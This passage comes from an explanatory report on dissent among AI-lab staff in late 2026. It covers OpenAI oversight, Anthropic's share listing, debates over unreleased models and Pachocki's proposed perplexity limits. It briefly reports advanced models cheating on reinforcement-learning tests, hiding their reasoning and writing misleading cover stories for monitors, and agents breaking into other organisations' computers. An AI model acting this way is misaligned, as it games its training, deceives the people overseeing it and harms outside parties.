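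Full answers would supply much of the missing evidence, but the lawmakers were in the minority and couldn't force OpenAI to provide them. Five days after they wrote, Democrats won both houses of Congress. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), they signaled that their oversight would cover AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. Democratic committee leaders will be able to issue subpoenas from January. Until Congress passes the federal whistleblower bill, though, OpenAI's staff will mostly have to rely on the company's word that it doesn't punish people for raising concerns.

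### What Anthropic's stock-market listing changed

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at $83 each, which valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion. Employees and others with options, the right to buy shares at a much lower price set earlier, had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September. They had already earned about $73 billion of this, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, and the other $46 billion gave them a reason to stay.

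Estimates of individual fortunes vary a lot because Anthropic didn't publish the figures. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimated that 5,100 employees held more than $1 million in equity, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. Sacra, a research firm, estimated that 2,800 current and former employees had at least $1 million in vested equity. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*, reported that someone who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would have about $66 million once the options vested.

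Non-founder employees could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day and another 35% after Anthropic published its first results. Most must sell the rest through a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date at least 30 days ahead, or 60 days for many of them, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. The company wants to prevent insider trading while letting executives discuss sensitive information with staff. This could help safety researchers, because managers have less reason to keep bad news from people who can't immediately trade on it.

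Suppose an employee holds $10 million in vested shares and sells $1 million on the first day. If she then publishes a warning and the share price falls by 5%, she loses $450,000 on paper. Her colleagues lose money too, and some of them may blame her. But one person's warning probably won't move the price that much. Coxon's warning had reached a very large audience two months before the sale, and investors still asked for several times as many shares as were available.

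The listing also gives employees more independence. Before it, they depended on the company to arrange occasional share sales, and OpenAI had once used the same kind of dependence to discourage criticism. After the second sale window, the employee in this example will have sold $4.5 million worth of shares at the offer price and can afford to lose her job. Daniel Kokotajlo had to risk most of his family's wealth to keep his right to criticize OpenAI. A rich employee needs much less courage to speak out, though she may still be reluctant to because she has grown used to the money and the job.

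Anthropic's founders also encouraged staff to give some of their shares to charity, and the company matches those gifts. If much of this money goes to AI safety research, the field will depend even more on people who have profited from a frontier lab. OpenAI is also preparing to go public, so its employees may soon face similar incentives.

### The debate over unreleased models

On November 24, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of both companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates but named hardly any of them.

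The sources gave two reasons for concern. Companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards the models for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to earn the reward. The most advanced models also showed less of their reasoning, and some wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Balesni and Korbak had been working on this problem.

Some people wanted the companies to stop releasing their best models and use them only internally, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. One compromise was to keep a model inside the company but let customers benefit from it through products for business, science or mathematics. Some insiders thought researchers would find a way to control such models, but others weren't convinced.

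Keeping a model private would protect the public from criminals who might misuse it. It would offer less protection from a model that misbehaves on its own, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an internal test. It would also leave a few companies with models that nobody else could use or examine, which is close to what LeCun had feared from safety rules. Stopping training would avoid both problems, but a lab that stopped alone might fall behind.

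Some employees also feared that their executives would choose profits over safety, and several said the executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. These complaints seem to conflict with Marks's remark that senior employees of AI developers are more worried than junior ones. But Mills's sources and Marks may have had different people in mind, and an executive can be very worried and still release the model.

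OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that it might hold back even when this was costly, and that it had already delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. Neither company, in the replies Mills quoted, denied that the debates were taking place. That makes the report fairly good evidence of a serious argument at the two companies, though some of its sources worked elsewhere. It gives little indication of how many people were on each side, since "many employees" could mean thirty or a thousand.

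The sources were anonymous, whereas in July employees had signed their names to a letter that their companies liked. The anonymity doesn't prove that the sources feared punishment, because they were describing unreleased products and would probably have broken their contracts by speaking openly.

### Pachocki's common limits

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had already publicly proposed that AI developers agree on common limits and promise not to cross them until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. He thought AI might produce fundamental advances in its own training methods as soon as 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*.

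Pachocki wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean, a kind of average, of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model that always gave it 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4. Under Pachocki's plan, developers might agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had better monitoring.

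A company can calculate perplexity during training, before the model is capable enough to cause trouble, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what counts as dangerous. But all the companies would have to use the same test text and adjust for the different ways their models divide words. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its perplexity. Pachocki allowed for this by proposing "other measurements", but those may be harder to agree on.

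Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reported that he didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should take effect. OpenAI had therefore not yet given anything up. Altman supported the proposal and called the essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile".

Pachocki's proposal was similar to the one Balesni had worked on, since both men wanted companies to agree not to advance AI beyond their ability to monitor it. This makes it less likely that OpenAI dismissed Balesni simply for his views. It also means OpenAI lost people who could have helped carry out a plan its own leaders supported.

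### Google, Meta and xAI

Most of the public dissent in these months came from OpenAI and Anthropic, but senior people at Google and Meta signed the July letter. Google's signers included Anca Dragan, who led its AI safety and alignment work. Meta's included its chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, who wrote that AI was progressing at a rate "that our society might not be ready for". Meta declined to comment on the letter, and Google didn't immediately respond to Gold, so these signers had less support from their employers than those at Anthropic.

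Google's staff protested more loudly about other subjects in 2026, particularly the Pentagon contract and the lifetime ban on criticizing the company. At Elon Musk's xAI, the most visible complaint was the lawsuit by a former engineer who said he lost his job over safety warnings. The Indian Express didn't name xAI among the companies whose employees signed the letter, but its list may have been incomplete.

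Employees who say nothing may be satisfied, frightened, or not very worried about superintelligence. Anthropic has always attracted people who worry about it, so it should have more open dissent on the subject than Meta or xAI even if all the companies treated critics equally well. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had also recently broken into other organizations' computers, which gave staff at both companies something specific to object to. A confidential survey at all five companies would be a better measure of how free employees feel to speak than the number of public resignations.
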